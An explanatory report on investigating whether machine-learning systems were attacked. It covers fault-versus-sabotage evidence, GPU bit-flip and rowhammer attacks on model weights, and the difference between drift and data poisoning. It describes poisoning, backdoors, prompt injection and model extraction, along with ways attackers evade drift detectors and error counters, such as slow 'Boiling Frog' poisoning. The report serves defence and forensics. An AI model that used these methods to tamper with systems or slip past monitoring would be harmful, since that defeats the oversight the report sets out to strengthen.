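# Detecting whether a machine-learning system has been attacked, and why attribution is harder than reporting

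## What would show that a machine-learning system was attacked?

To build a machine-learning system, engineers collect examples, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers (the weights) until the model's answers fit them. Other software then runs the finished model. When the system starts to give wrong answers, the cause may be a hardware fault, a software bug, a change in the world or deliberate interference. These are hard to tell apart, mainly because innocent and hostile causes often leave the same traces.

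Suppose a bank's model for flagging fraudulent card payments misses 2% of frauds for a year, and then the rate rises to 6% within a month. The rise alone doesn't show that the model was attacked, because causes other than an attack could also produce it. Customers may have changed how they shop, so that payments no longer resemble the training data (engineers call this drift). A software update may have started sending amounts in cents where the model expects euros. A contractor may have mislabelled examples before the last retraining. A processor may be returning wrong values with no error signal (silent data corruption). If it was an attack, fraudsters may have worked out which payments get through, somebody may have slipped false examples into the training data, or an employee may have swapped the file that holds the weights.

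A fault is an unintended failure in hardware, software or data. An attack is a deliberate act that makes the system misbehave, leak information or fail. An incident is an event that harmed or endangered a system or people, whatever its cause, so the bank has had an incident whichever explanation is right. *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019), an early policy study of the subject, separates malicious from accidental interference only by intent. This distinction is hard for an investigator to apply, because intent is a fact about a person and the model's weights don't record it.

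### The pipeline, and what can change in it

The pipeline that produces a model's answers consists of data collection, training, stored weights, serving software and hardware. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an AI system into stages according to the evidence each one leaves. It leaves most of these stages unordered because an investigator who suspects one stage should still search the others.

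Data collection can go wrong without an attack, for example when a team gathers too few examples of some group or buys a set with bad labels. An attacker who reaches the data can also add, change or delete examples. This is a form of poisoning, which means tampering with training data, or with documents that a model retrieves while answering, to change its behaviour. In one of Herpig's examples, an attacker deletes every blue-eyed person from a set of photographs of criminals, and a facial-recognition system that learns from the rest may let blue-eyed criminals pass. A careless collection with no blue-eyed people would produce much the same system, and Herpig points out that an attacker who merely knew of such a gap could exploit it. Any evidence that distinguishes the accident from the attack is outside the model, in the raw data, server access logs, correspondence with data sellers and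 payment records that Staeves and colleagues list for data collection.

Next, people and programs clean and label the data. Crowd workers and AI systems that label or generate examples can all make mistakes. If an attacker changes records at this stage, after the quality checks, the changes are more likely to stay in the data. If the team kept copies of the partly prepared data, those copies can show at which step a record changed.

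Training can fail through a bad setting or a bug, but an attacker can also use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image model return the attacker's chosen label. The attacker usually needs to influence both the training data (or the training code) and the later inputs that carry the trigger. A backdoored model can perform normally on inputs without the trigger, so the bank's error rate might never change.

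After training, the finished weights are stored in a file. Somebody may deploy the wrong version by mistake, or a copy may be damaged in transfer. In weight tampering, an attacker deliberately changes the stored numbers without altering the training data. The attacker does not need to break into the bank to do this, because anyone can download a publicly shared model, alter it and share the altered version. Herpig judged such changes difficult to detect and even harder to attribute.

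Serving software feeds inputs to the model and acts on its outputs. The euro-and-cent bug would live here. So would three attacks that leave the model exactly as its makers built it:

- Evasion means altering an input so that an unmodified model gets it wrong, as when a fraudster splits one large payment into several small ones that look ordinary.
- Prompt injection works on language models. The application joins its own trusted instructions to text from elsewhere, and the attacker hides instructions in that text, for example in an email that an assistant will read.
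- Model extraction steals the model, or details of how it works. The attacker can send it many queries and train a copy on the answers, or simply copy the file, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, observe.

An extraction attack can succeed without changing any of the system's answers. An investigator who looks only for a rising error rate will miss it, so a lack of symptoms is weak evidence that nobody attacked the system.

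The lowest layer is the hardware, where chips sometimes compute wrongly or bits in memory flip. An attacker can also cause memory errors through a rowhammer attack, in which a program without special privileges disturbs memory on the machine it shares with the victim's model.

Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary. That is reasonable for a vocabulary of attacks, but an investigator who used it as a checklist would have no category for these flaws. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include drift in their list of root causes and add what they call a null hypothesis: the model worked as built, nobody attacked it, and the output was harmful anyway.

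### Four questions

An investigation has four questions to answer, usually in this order:

1. Did something go wrong?
2. Was it deliberate?
3. Which kind of attack was it?
4. Who did it?

These questions are not always answered in order, since a confession can establish who attacked the system before anyone knows how. But each answer usually needs evidence that the earlier ones did not.

Reporting an incident only requires knowing whether something went wrong. The bank can report that its model missed three times as many frauds as usual, when this began, and what it cost customers, and the report will be true whatever the cause. Bieringer and colleagues examined an OECD reporting format and counted 29 fields on matters such as who suffered harm and how much, with none about an attacker. The reporting duty they cite from the EU's AI Act also depends on harm and impact. Reports meant to help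 others defend themselves need more information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety reporting, which starts from a harmful event, from security reporting, which also needs information about the attacker.

Attribution means establishing what kind of attack caused an incident, and then who was responsible. It requires answering all the remaining questions, and each answer can be wrong for a different reason.

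Public accounts are a poor guide to whether harm was deliberate. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out) and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of the records and found two that their own sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Better evidence doesn't always settle the question. Bieringer and colleagues single out poisoning aimed at one part of the data, such as one group of customers, as particularly hard to distinguish from a non-security cause.

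Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to examine how investigators might identify the kind of attack. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the store the assistant consults, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. In their example, the company that made the model can inspect the training data and trace the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm, which has the logs but not the weights, reaches medium confidence. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can show that the harm was systematic but cannot identify the cause. These confidence levels are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgement, not measurements, but they seem right that the same incident supports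 different conclusions depending on what the investigator can access.

To illustrate the problem of attribution, Herpig gives the example of someone sticking patches on a road to misdirect self-driving cars. An investigator might establish exactly how the attack worked and still have no way to prove who put the patches there.

### Weighing the evidence

Odds make it easier to see what a piece of evidence is worth. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is a single multiplication:

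*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (how often sabotage produces the evidence ÷ how often faults produce it)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a company training a large model sees 50 faults for every act of sabotage. Before considering any evidence, the odds of sabotage are 1 to 50, or about 2%. Then the loss, which measures the model's error during training, suddenly jumps. If a single fault is as likely to cause such a jump as a single act of sabotage, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 50.

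Then someone finds a login to the training cluster that no one can explain. Suppose such logins turn up in 2% of faults, because people forget what they did or share accounts, and in 60% of sabotage cases. The login is then 30 times as likely in a sabotage case as in a fault, so the odds of sabotage rise from 1:50 to 30:50, or a probability of 37.5%. For example, out of 5,000 faults and 100 acts of sabotage, 100 faults and 60 acts of sabotage would come with an unexplained login, so 60 of those 160 cases would be sabotage.

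Even a dramatic symptom is no evidence for either an attack or a fault if both produce it equally often. A loss spike justifies an investigation but gives no reason to suspect sabotage. The login is fairly strong evidence of an attack, but a fault is still more likely than not.

A thorough search that finds no unexplained login is also evidence. It would happen in 98% of faults and 40% of sabotage cases, which lowers the odds of sabotage to about 1 to 122. This assumes that the company would have recorded any such login. Multiplying in further evidence is valid only when each item adds something new, so two log entries from the same login count once. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to pass it. If attackers learn that defenders look for strange logins, they will use a colleague's ordinary account, and fewer than 60% of sabotage cases will involve an unexplained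 login.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence, and hardly anyone has good figures for them. Wang and colleagues provide one of the few counts. Of the 72 incidents in their catalogue in which agents did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. That makes the odds about six to one against an attack, rather than the fifty to one assumed above. With those odds, the same login would raise the probability of an attack to about 83%.

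That ratio is not a reliable estimate for a training cluster. The count covers publicly reported incidents with AI agents, and Wang and colleagues excluded those caused by the vendor's own infrastructure, which would include many ordinary faults. The count also misses attacks that nobody noticed. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, since a second AI model that judged the 72 cases without seeing the original labels agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66. A ratio based on the whole catalogue would be even less reliable, because 89 of its 199 eligible incidents are attacks that researchers staged on shipped products, which are little evidence of how often real attacks happen.

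### Why ordinary intrusions are easier to recognise

Investigators of ordinary break-ins often have evidence that almost no fault can produce. A failing disk may garble a file, but it will not write a working program that sends passwords to a stranger. If such code turned up in 60% of sabotage cases and 0.05% of faults (again, invented numbers), finding it would multiply the odds of sabotage by 1,200. Odds of 1 to 50 would become 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. This is why altered files or foreign code are often evidence of an attack in themselves.

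A model seldom provides such clear evidence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says a model's vulnerabilities are harder to pin down than those of ordinary software because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model. An investigator has no line of code to compare with what the programmer intended. Bieringer and colleagues note that a security flaw in ordinary software can be attributed to a specific part of the program. In an AI system, the flaw may come from polluted data, reused weights or the surrounding code, and they think proving the exact cause may be impossible. Even finding a poisoned example in the training set may not prove that the attack affected the model.

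Herpig argued in 2019 that machine learning makes attacks harder to detect and attribute. An investigator has to notice unusual behaviour, distinguish it from a developer's mistake and trace it back to the point of interference, which in Herpig's view requires a full understanding of how the model reaches its decisions. The defect may also persist, because a model can go years without retraining, while vendors patch ordinary software regularly. Even retraining can carry the defect into the new version if it uses the same poisoned data.

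Full understanding of the model is probably necessary only for evidence that comes from the model itself. The login in the worked example changed the odds thirtyfold, and using it required no understanding of the model's weights. Similar evidence may often exist. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on the model, and that documented operational incidents are still relatively few. An attacker who steals a password to reach the training data may leave the same traces as an intruder in any other computer system.

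Attacks that need no break-in are hard to detect. A fraudster who splits up payments, or a stranger who puts false text on a public web page that a later model will be trained on, never logs in to anything the defender controls. The investigator can then rely only on the model's behaviour and on how likely an attack was to begin with.

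## Can a hardware fault be told from sabotage?

A flipped bit looks the same whether a worn transistor or an attacker flipped it, so the damage itself gives an investigator little help. Most of the useful evidence is in records about the machine, such as its error counts and who was running programs on it. Studying the damage is still useful because it shows how much harm an ordinary fault can do, and therefore which symptoms are no reason for suspicion.

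### How a wrong number gets past the checks

A processor has no general way to check its own arithmetic. A small manufacturing defect or wear in a transistor can delay a signal inside the chip slightly, causing the chip to store the wrong value. The program keeps running because the value looks like an ordinary number. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-PRISM* that such a defect may appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds, so a chip can pass its factory tests and still fail under the load of a long training run.

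Memory is better protected. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with each block of data. In the usual scheme, the hardware can repair one flipped bit per block but can only detect two. Three flipped bits can produce the same check pattern as a single flipped bit somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and passes the block on as good.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that ECC cannot catch an error that happens during a calculation or on an unprotected connection. If a circuit multiplies two numbers wrongly, ECC will preserve the wrong product.

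### What one flipped bit does

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In the common FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent and ten hold a fraction (the mantissa). The number is the fraction part, between 1 and 2, multiplied by a power of two. Number the exponent bits from j = 0 at the bottom to j = 4 at the top. Changing bit j from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by

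*2^(2^j)*

and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, use this rule to predict which errors do the most harm.

A weight of 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2^−6. FP16 adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes them to 25, or 11001, which multiplies the weight by 2^16 = 65,536, to about 1,311. Flipping the exponent bit for j = 2 would give 0.32, and flipping the one for j = 3, which is already 1, would shrink the weight to about 0.00008. Flipping one fraction bit could raise the weight to at most about 0.028.

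The top exponent bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2. Nearly all the weights in a typical model are that small, so flipping this bit almost always makes a weight enormous. The bfloat16 format, popular for training, has eight exponent bits, and flipping the top one changes a number by a factor of 2^128.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested this by training small language models on a single GPU (the chip that does most machine-learning computation) and flipping chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the model's final performance. Errors did far more harm in the backward pass, where the program works out how to change each weight, than in the forward pass, where the model produces its answers. In their longer runs, each injected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, although they injected faults much more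 often than real hardware produces them.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faults in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They had access to 15 nodes (servers, each with several accelerator chips) that had failed a cloud provider's routine tests because they silently computed wrong values. Some had worked correctly at first and developed faults after use in training.

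Ma and colleagues paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at once. Two healthy machines can normally give slightly different answers, because their chips may add numbers in a different order and each addition rounds. The researchers prevented this with a compiler that fixes the order of the instructions. They confirmed that all their healthy nodes then agreed exactly, so any difference on a faulty node had to come from its hardware.

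To see individual errors, they compared the output of each part of the model and then overwrote the faulty node's output with the correct one, so that errors didn't spread into the next measurement. On the worst node, about 2.9% of the values from one part of the model were wrong. On another node, the rate was about 7 in 10^15, and three nodes made no errors in this test. Errors tended to come in bursts with clean stretches between them. At the worst moments on several nodes, the wrong values were off by more than a hundred times the correct value on average.

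Little of this reached the gradient, the list of adjustments that training makes to the weights at each step. Ma and colleagues compared the gradients on each pair of nodes and reset the weights after every step. In the worst case, the error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

They then let the errors accumulate. When they trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty node was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights moved steadily apart. One node matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues think an error mainly triggers the drift by nudging training onto a different path, and the training problem itself then drives the paths apart.

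Models with different weights can be equally accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing language model, Mistral-7B, on six question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's, and their answers differed no more than if the healthy node had shuffled the training data differently. The loss spiked in some runs, and several of these recovered. But on one node, the loss spiked near the end of training for the CosmosQA task, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91% for the healthy node's model. The same node produced normal models for other tasks.

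A bad server caused those results, but an investigator who saw nothing else could easily suspect sabotage, since one task was ruined, others were untouched and no error message appeared. Fifteen nodes is a small sample, and the provider's tests had already caught all of them, so it leaves out any defects too subtle for those tests.

Such faults were already routine in the large training runs of 2023 and 2024. Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. The run used about 16,000 GPUs and had 419 unplanned interruptions in total, according to the breakdown reproduced in Lockwood's online notes on large computing systems. These counts leave out any corruption that nobody noticed.

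### Faults that barely move the loss

Unlike Ma and colleagues, who could not choose where their nodes made errors, Xia and colleagues injected errors into one computation at a time. They recorded the largest jump in the loss and the difference in loss that remained when training ended. In their main tests, on two small language models, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in 1% of training steps.

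In the forward pass, the effect of an error depended heavily on where it occurred. The attention part of a language model computes a query, a key and a value for each word. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each word should draw on the others, then mixes the values in those proportions. Errors in the values made the loss jump, but later clean steps largely undid the damage. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, yet left some of the largest differences at the end.

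The likely reason is that the model turns the query-key comparisons into proportions that add up to one, which limits how large an error can look in later calculations. The proportions are still wrong, and training adjusts the weights to fit them. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the hardware was sound. Deliberate damage to the query-key comparisons would presumably be just as hard to notice, although Xia and colleagues tested only random errors.

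Tyagi and colleagues studied defects that stay in a chip and keep causing errors. They simulated faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, collected more than 6,000 error patterns and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with normal perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). Some of the others crashed, and some settled at a worse level without producing the undefined values that standard monitoring checks for. In some runs, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted, and the resulting models scored lower on two language tests despite near-normal perplexity.

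In one of their examples, a simulated defect in a multiplication unit corrupted three-by-three patches of numbers, and every corrupted number had the same bit flipped. A broken circuit can therefore produce damage regular enough to look deliberate, which makes attribution harder.

### Attacks that leave the same damage

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show that rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory on a shared machine, works on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped one bit in one weight of each of five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. Flipping the top exponent bit cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less. Flipping a bit in the fraction made almost no difference.

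These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, each hitting a different weight. On average, though, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy. The researchers ran the attack with ECC turned off.

If a failing memory cell had caused the flip in the worked example, turning 0.02 into 1,311, the model would have failed in the same way, and nothing in the weights would distinguish the hardware fault from sabotage.

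ECC stopped that attack, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, published a much stronger one. With ECC off, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU. With ECC on, they could test only an A6000. There they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one silent error. In the silent case, three bits had flipped, and ECC wrongly changed a fourth and counted the result as a successful repair. (The higher counts of 387 and two in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* come from the tests with ECC off.)

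The campaign took days and produced only one silent error, which the team used to take full control of the host computer rather than to corrupt a model. This is arguably worse for an investigator, since an attacker with that much control can edit the weights directly and can often edit the logs as well.

Even the errors that ECC detected could mislead the GPU's owner. These GPUs replace failing rows of memory with spares, and when a section of memory runs out of spares, the card sets a flag that makes it eligible for return as defective. The attack triggered this flag on the A6000 within 18 hours. An owner who saw only the flag would probably conclude that the card had worn out, and might return it to the manufacturer, giving up the main physical evidence of the attack.

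These attacks have had limited reach so far. In the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on GPUs with HBM, the type of memory in the H100s that trained Llama 3. A better attack might still succeed, so this doesn't prove HBM is immune, but HBM is evidence against such an attack, and the type of card is easy to check. Both papers describe demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on someone else's system. Hardware faults are routine in large training runs, so before weighing other evidence, investigators should consider a fault much more likely than sabotage.

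### Running the job again

The natural first test is to repeat the computation. Lockwood, in *silent data corruption*, describes the usual procedure of going back to a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint), recomputing, and seeing whether the strange behaviour returns. Repeating the computation on a second device as well narrows down where the problem is.

| Result of the repeat | Fault that would explain it | Attack that would explain it |
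|---|---|---|
| Right on the same device | A passing or intermittent error | The attacker flipped a bit and stopped |
| Wrong on the same device, right on another | A lasting defect in the device | The attacker is still running programs on the device |
| Wrong on both devices | A software bug, bad data or a checkpoint saved after the fault | Someone tampered with the data, code or checkpoint |

Every result has both an innocent and a hostile explanation, so repetition is much better at finding the faulty component than at establishing intent.

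Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats the steps where they occur. Monitoring slowed training by about 1%, and repeating the flagged steps brought the final loss back to its fault-free level. However, the researchers switched off the injected faults during the repeats, whereas a real defect would still be present. They also acknowledge that harmful updates can have causes other than hardware.

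Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results, and use lighter checks elsewhere. This slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. The comparison assumes that an error will not affect both computations identically, so it would miss a lasting defect that produces the same wrong result each time. Their lighter check on the rest of the forward pass raised no false alarms in 200 clean steps, but it caught only 15% to 35% of the smaller faults.

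Using a second device solves the problem of repeated mistakes but requires more hardware. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping a spare copy of the model that recomputes one machine's work at each step. They favoured recomputation because adding checksums to matrix multiplications, which takes less computation, had not reliably detected the errors on their faulty nodes.

Checking for a hardware fault can also make it less likely to appear. In one study, a node produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but rarely did when they compared every part of the model. The researchers think the extra comparisons left the chips less busy, and so less likely to fail. A clean repeat under close observation is therefore weak evidence that a device is healthy. Two runs on healthy hardware can also disagree unless the operator has made the whole computation deterministic.

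When a model is only answering queries, its weights should not change, so the operator can check for a fault more directly by comparing the copy in GPU memory with the original file, bit by bit. A difference points to corrupted memory, which a failing cell or rowhammer could cause. If the weights match but the answers are still wrong, an arithmetic fault becomes more likely, although a flip in a temporary value is also possible. The operator has to make this comparison before restarting the service, because a restart overwrites the evidence with clean weights. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with.

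### Error counts

OSG (2026), in a security notice to research computing centres, passes on NVIDIA's advice to watch for ECC errors, unexpected GPU resets and replaced memory rows. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers go further and advise operators to treat a spike in corrected errors as an attack in progress. This is a sensible emergency rule, since moving work off one card takes little effort. It is less useful for deciding what happened, because failing memory can also cause a spike.

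The size of a spike in memory errors might help, but only if the investigator knows how often a card with failing memory produces them. In Meta's Llama 3 run, faulty GPU memory caused 72 interruptions in 54 days across about 16,000 GPUs, or one for every 12,000 days of a GPU's work. GPUThor caused about 23 uncorrectable errors a day on a single card, which is roughly 280,000 times as often, even if the two kinds of memory are not strictly comparable. But Meta's figure is an average over thousands of mostly healthy cards, and a very bad card might also produce dozens of errors a day. Without a rate for failing cards, a high count shows that something is wrong with the card's memory but not much about who or what caused it.

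Reading the counters adds almost no overhead, but ECC has to be on. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. The counters also miss arithmetic errors. NVIDIA's logs do not record which bit flipped in a corrected error, and the silent error in the GPUThor tests would have appeared as another successful correction.

The count of corrected errors from before the incident may be more useful. In the GPUThor tests, finding suitable bits on the ECC-protected card without causing the uncorrectable errors that crash it took about four days. Corrected errors should have accumulated during that time, so an investigator should check the days before the damage as well as the hour it happened.

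### Who else was using the machine

Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU. GPUHammer assumes that the attacker and victim are cloud customers taking turns on one card. According to the paper, two NVIDIA features would block the attack, one that divides a card's memory between customers and one that reserves whole cards for a single customer. If records show that either feature was in use, an attack of this kind by another customer is unlikely.

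An unshared card can still be attacked because, as The Next Web points out, a downloaded model or software package can contain hostile code. The GPUThor attack on the ECC-protected card assumed a single user. An investigator therefore needs a list of the programs that ran on the card as well as a list of its customers.

Other customers' jobs are nearly always running on a shared cluster, so their presence alone is weak evidence of sabotage. Timing could be stronger evidence. If errors start and stop with one customer's jobs and follow that customer to other cards, a worn chip is a poor explanation. If the errors stay with the card after the customer leaves, a hardware fault is more likely. This test needs more than one card, because a demanding but innocent job can expose a hidden defect. It also doesn't work against an attacker who strikes once and leaves.

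Keeping these records costs a cloud provider little, but the victim may have no right to see them. Giving every customer a separate card would prevent the problem, but it costs more.

### Whether the bits look well chosen

An attacker wants bit flips that change the model's behavior, whereas a hardware fault flips bits regardless of their effect. A flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight may suggest an attack but does not prove one, since a random flip in that weight would land there one time in 16.

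If an investigation started because a model failed, the position of a single flipped bit is nearly worthless as evidence of intent. A flip in the fraction bits usually changes nothing noticeable, so nobody investigates it. Most faults that do cause visible damage will involve high exponent bits, as an attack would.

Accidental flips of this kind aren't very rare. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier simulations in which almost half of a model's weights were vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit. If that holds for 16-bit weights, about one random flip in 32 would do serious damage. Repeated flips in the same bit position are also weak evidence of sabotage, given the simulated defect that Tyagi and colleagues described. Attackers can't freely choose which bits to flip, because they depend on which memory cells happen to be weak. Of the four flips that Lin and colleagues tried on their image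 models, two landed in the fraction and did almost nothing.

Several bit flips that together produced a result useful to someone would be much stronger evidence of sabotage. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips to plant backdoors. A fault could flip any one of the necessary bits, but it would be very unlikely to flip all of them and no others. To find such a pattern, the investigator needs the altered weights and a clean copy from before the attack, stored where the attacker could not reach it.

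## Can ordinary drift be told from data poisoning?

An investigator usually cannot tell ordinary drift from data poisoning by looking at the data alone. A drift detector can show that a model's inputs or its error rate have changed, but an ordinary change in the world and an attack on the data can produce the same change. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know where the data came from or have some correct answers that the attacker could not alter.

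### Three kinds of drift

Take the bank's fraud filter again. Let x stand for the details of a payment (the amount, the time, the shop) and y for the correct answer, fraud or not fraud. Drift is a change in p(x, y), the probability of each combination, and its name depends on which part changes:

- In covariate shift, the mix of payments p(x) changes, but a payment with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Holiday shopping has this effect when it brings more large purchases.
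- In label shift, the share of frauds p(y) changes, but frauds and honest payments each look the way they used to. This happens if a gang buys a batch of stolen card numbers and uses them in the usual way.
- In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same payment now has a different chance of being fraudulent. This happens if fraudsters switch from gift cards to groceries.

Concept drift can leave the inputs looking the same. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 gift-card payments and 1,000 grocery payments a day, and all ten daily frauds involve gift cards. If the fraudsters move to groceries and the daily totals stay the same, a program that monitors only the payments will detect no change, but the filter will miss every fraud. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of network-attack detection, describes concept drift as harder to observe and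 more damaging than a shift in the inputs.

An attacker can imitate all of these. Fake payments change the apparent p(x), and false labels change the apparent p(y | x).

### How a drift detector works

Most detectors compare a reference window of data, such as last spring's payments, with a recent one. A two-sample test then calculates how often two samples from the same source would differ this much by chance.

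For a single number, such as the payment amount, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(z) be the share of payments in a window that are no larger than z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

*Z = maximum over z of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|*

If 62% of the reference payments were €40 or less, and only 50% of the recent ones are, the gap at €40 is 0.12. With 1,000 payments in each window, any gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so the test rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed. With 100 payments in each, the gap would have to exceed 0.19, so a gap of 0.12 would not be significant. With a million in each, a gap of 0.002 is significant.

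Checking one feature at a time can miss a change in how features combine. If large payments move from daytime to night and small ones move the other way, the amounts and the hours may each look normal. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) deals with this by comparing whole payments. It uses a similarity score, often exp(−distance²/σ), which is 1 for identical payments and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart:

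*MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the recent window − 2 × average similarity between the windows*

If both windows come from the same source, payments are as similar across windows as within them, and the result is close to zero. The program shuffles the payments between the windows many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large it could be by chance.

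*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) became a standard comparison of these methods. It used two public image collections, altered in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some examples of one class. The best method overall ran the images through an already trained classifier and applied a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of its output scores, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the method detected 66% of shifts even with 10,000 images.

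A rejection means that a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed. It doesn't give the probability that something changed. A bank that tests one feature every hour at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a day. A rejection also doesn't show that the change matters. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used for two decades. Many of the sixes leaned slightly further to the right in the training set, but this didn't harm the classifier.

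To judge whether a shift was harmful, researchers in one study trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then checked the model's answers on the images that looked most clearly new. This needed far fewer labels than checking every image, but somebody still had to supply correct ones.

The researchers' attacked images are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The alterations were meant to fool the classifier, not the drift test, and the best method still detected 90% of these shifts with 10,000 images. The researchers say they don't offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks, because an attacker could change the inputs without changing the compressed version that the test examines.

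### How many cases it takes

A bank that has correct labels can watch the error rate directly, which also catches concept drift. The difficulty is the number of labels. To compare accuracy p₁ in an old window with p₂ in a new one, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing a real change, each window needs roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

cases. For a fall from 90% to 89%, this is 7.84 × 0.1879 ÷ 0.0001, or about 14,700 labelled cases per window. A fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 200. The fraud example at the start, in which the share of missed frauds rose from 2% to 6%, would take about 370 known frauds in each window.

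The labels may also arrive late. Suppose the bank learns the true outcome of 500 payments a day, but only a month after each payment, because customers have to notice and dispute a charge. Collecting 14,700 cases takes another month, so the bank would confirm a one-point fall about two months after it began. A filter that retrains every week will have learned from the changed data about eight times by then.

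If a model starts to fail on a rare kind of input, one that makes up 1 in 100,000 cases, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.001 percentage points, say from 90% to 89.999%. Detecting that drop would take about 14 billion labelled cases per window. A window of 14,700 has a 14% chance of containing at least one affected input. A backdoor can therefore escape an accuracy monitor indefinitely. The practical alternative is to monitor small groups of inputs separately, but somebody has to choose the groups in advance, and each group needs enough labelled cases.

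### Attacks that look like drift

A drift detector's result depends only on the two windows of data it compares. If an attacker supplies records that an honest change could also have produced, no test on those windows can tell the two explanations apart. If attacks and honest changes set off the alarm equally often, an alarm doesn't change the odds that the cause was an attack rather than an honest change. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the investigator more certain that something changed.

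An attacker can also escape notice by moving slowly. Many systems retrain on recent data to keep up with real changes, and this moves the reference window too. An attacker who keeps each week's change just within the limit can shift what counts as normal a long way.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measured this on a detector for traffic floods on Abilene, an American research network. The detector learned the few patterns that explained most of the variation in normal traffic, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The simulated attacker controlled one entry point and wanted to send a flood along a particular route. Beforehand, the attacker sent junk traffic along that route, mostly when it was already busy. This made large swings there more common, and at the next retraining the detector learned to treat them as normal.

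Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. After one week of junk traffic that raised the route's average traffic by 10%, it missed 28%. The researchers then spread the poisoning over several weeks, a method they call Boiling Frog. Each week, the detector retrained on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. When the attacker raised average traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

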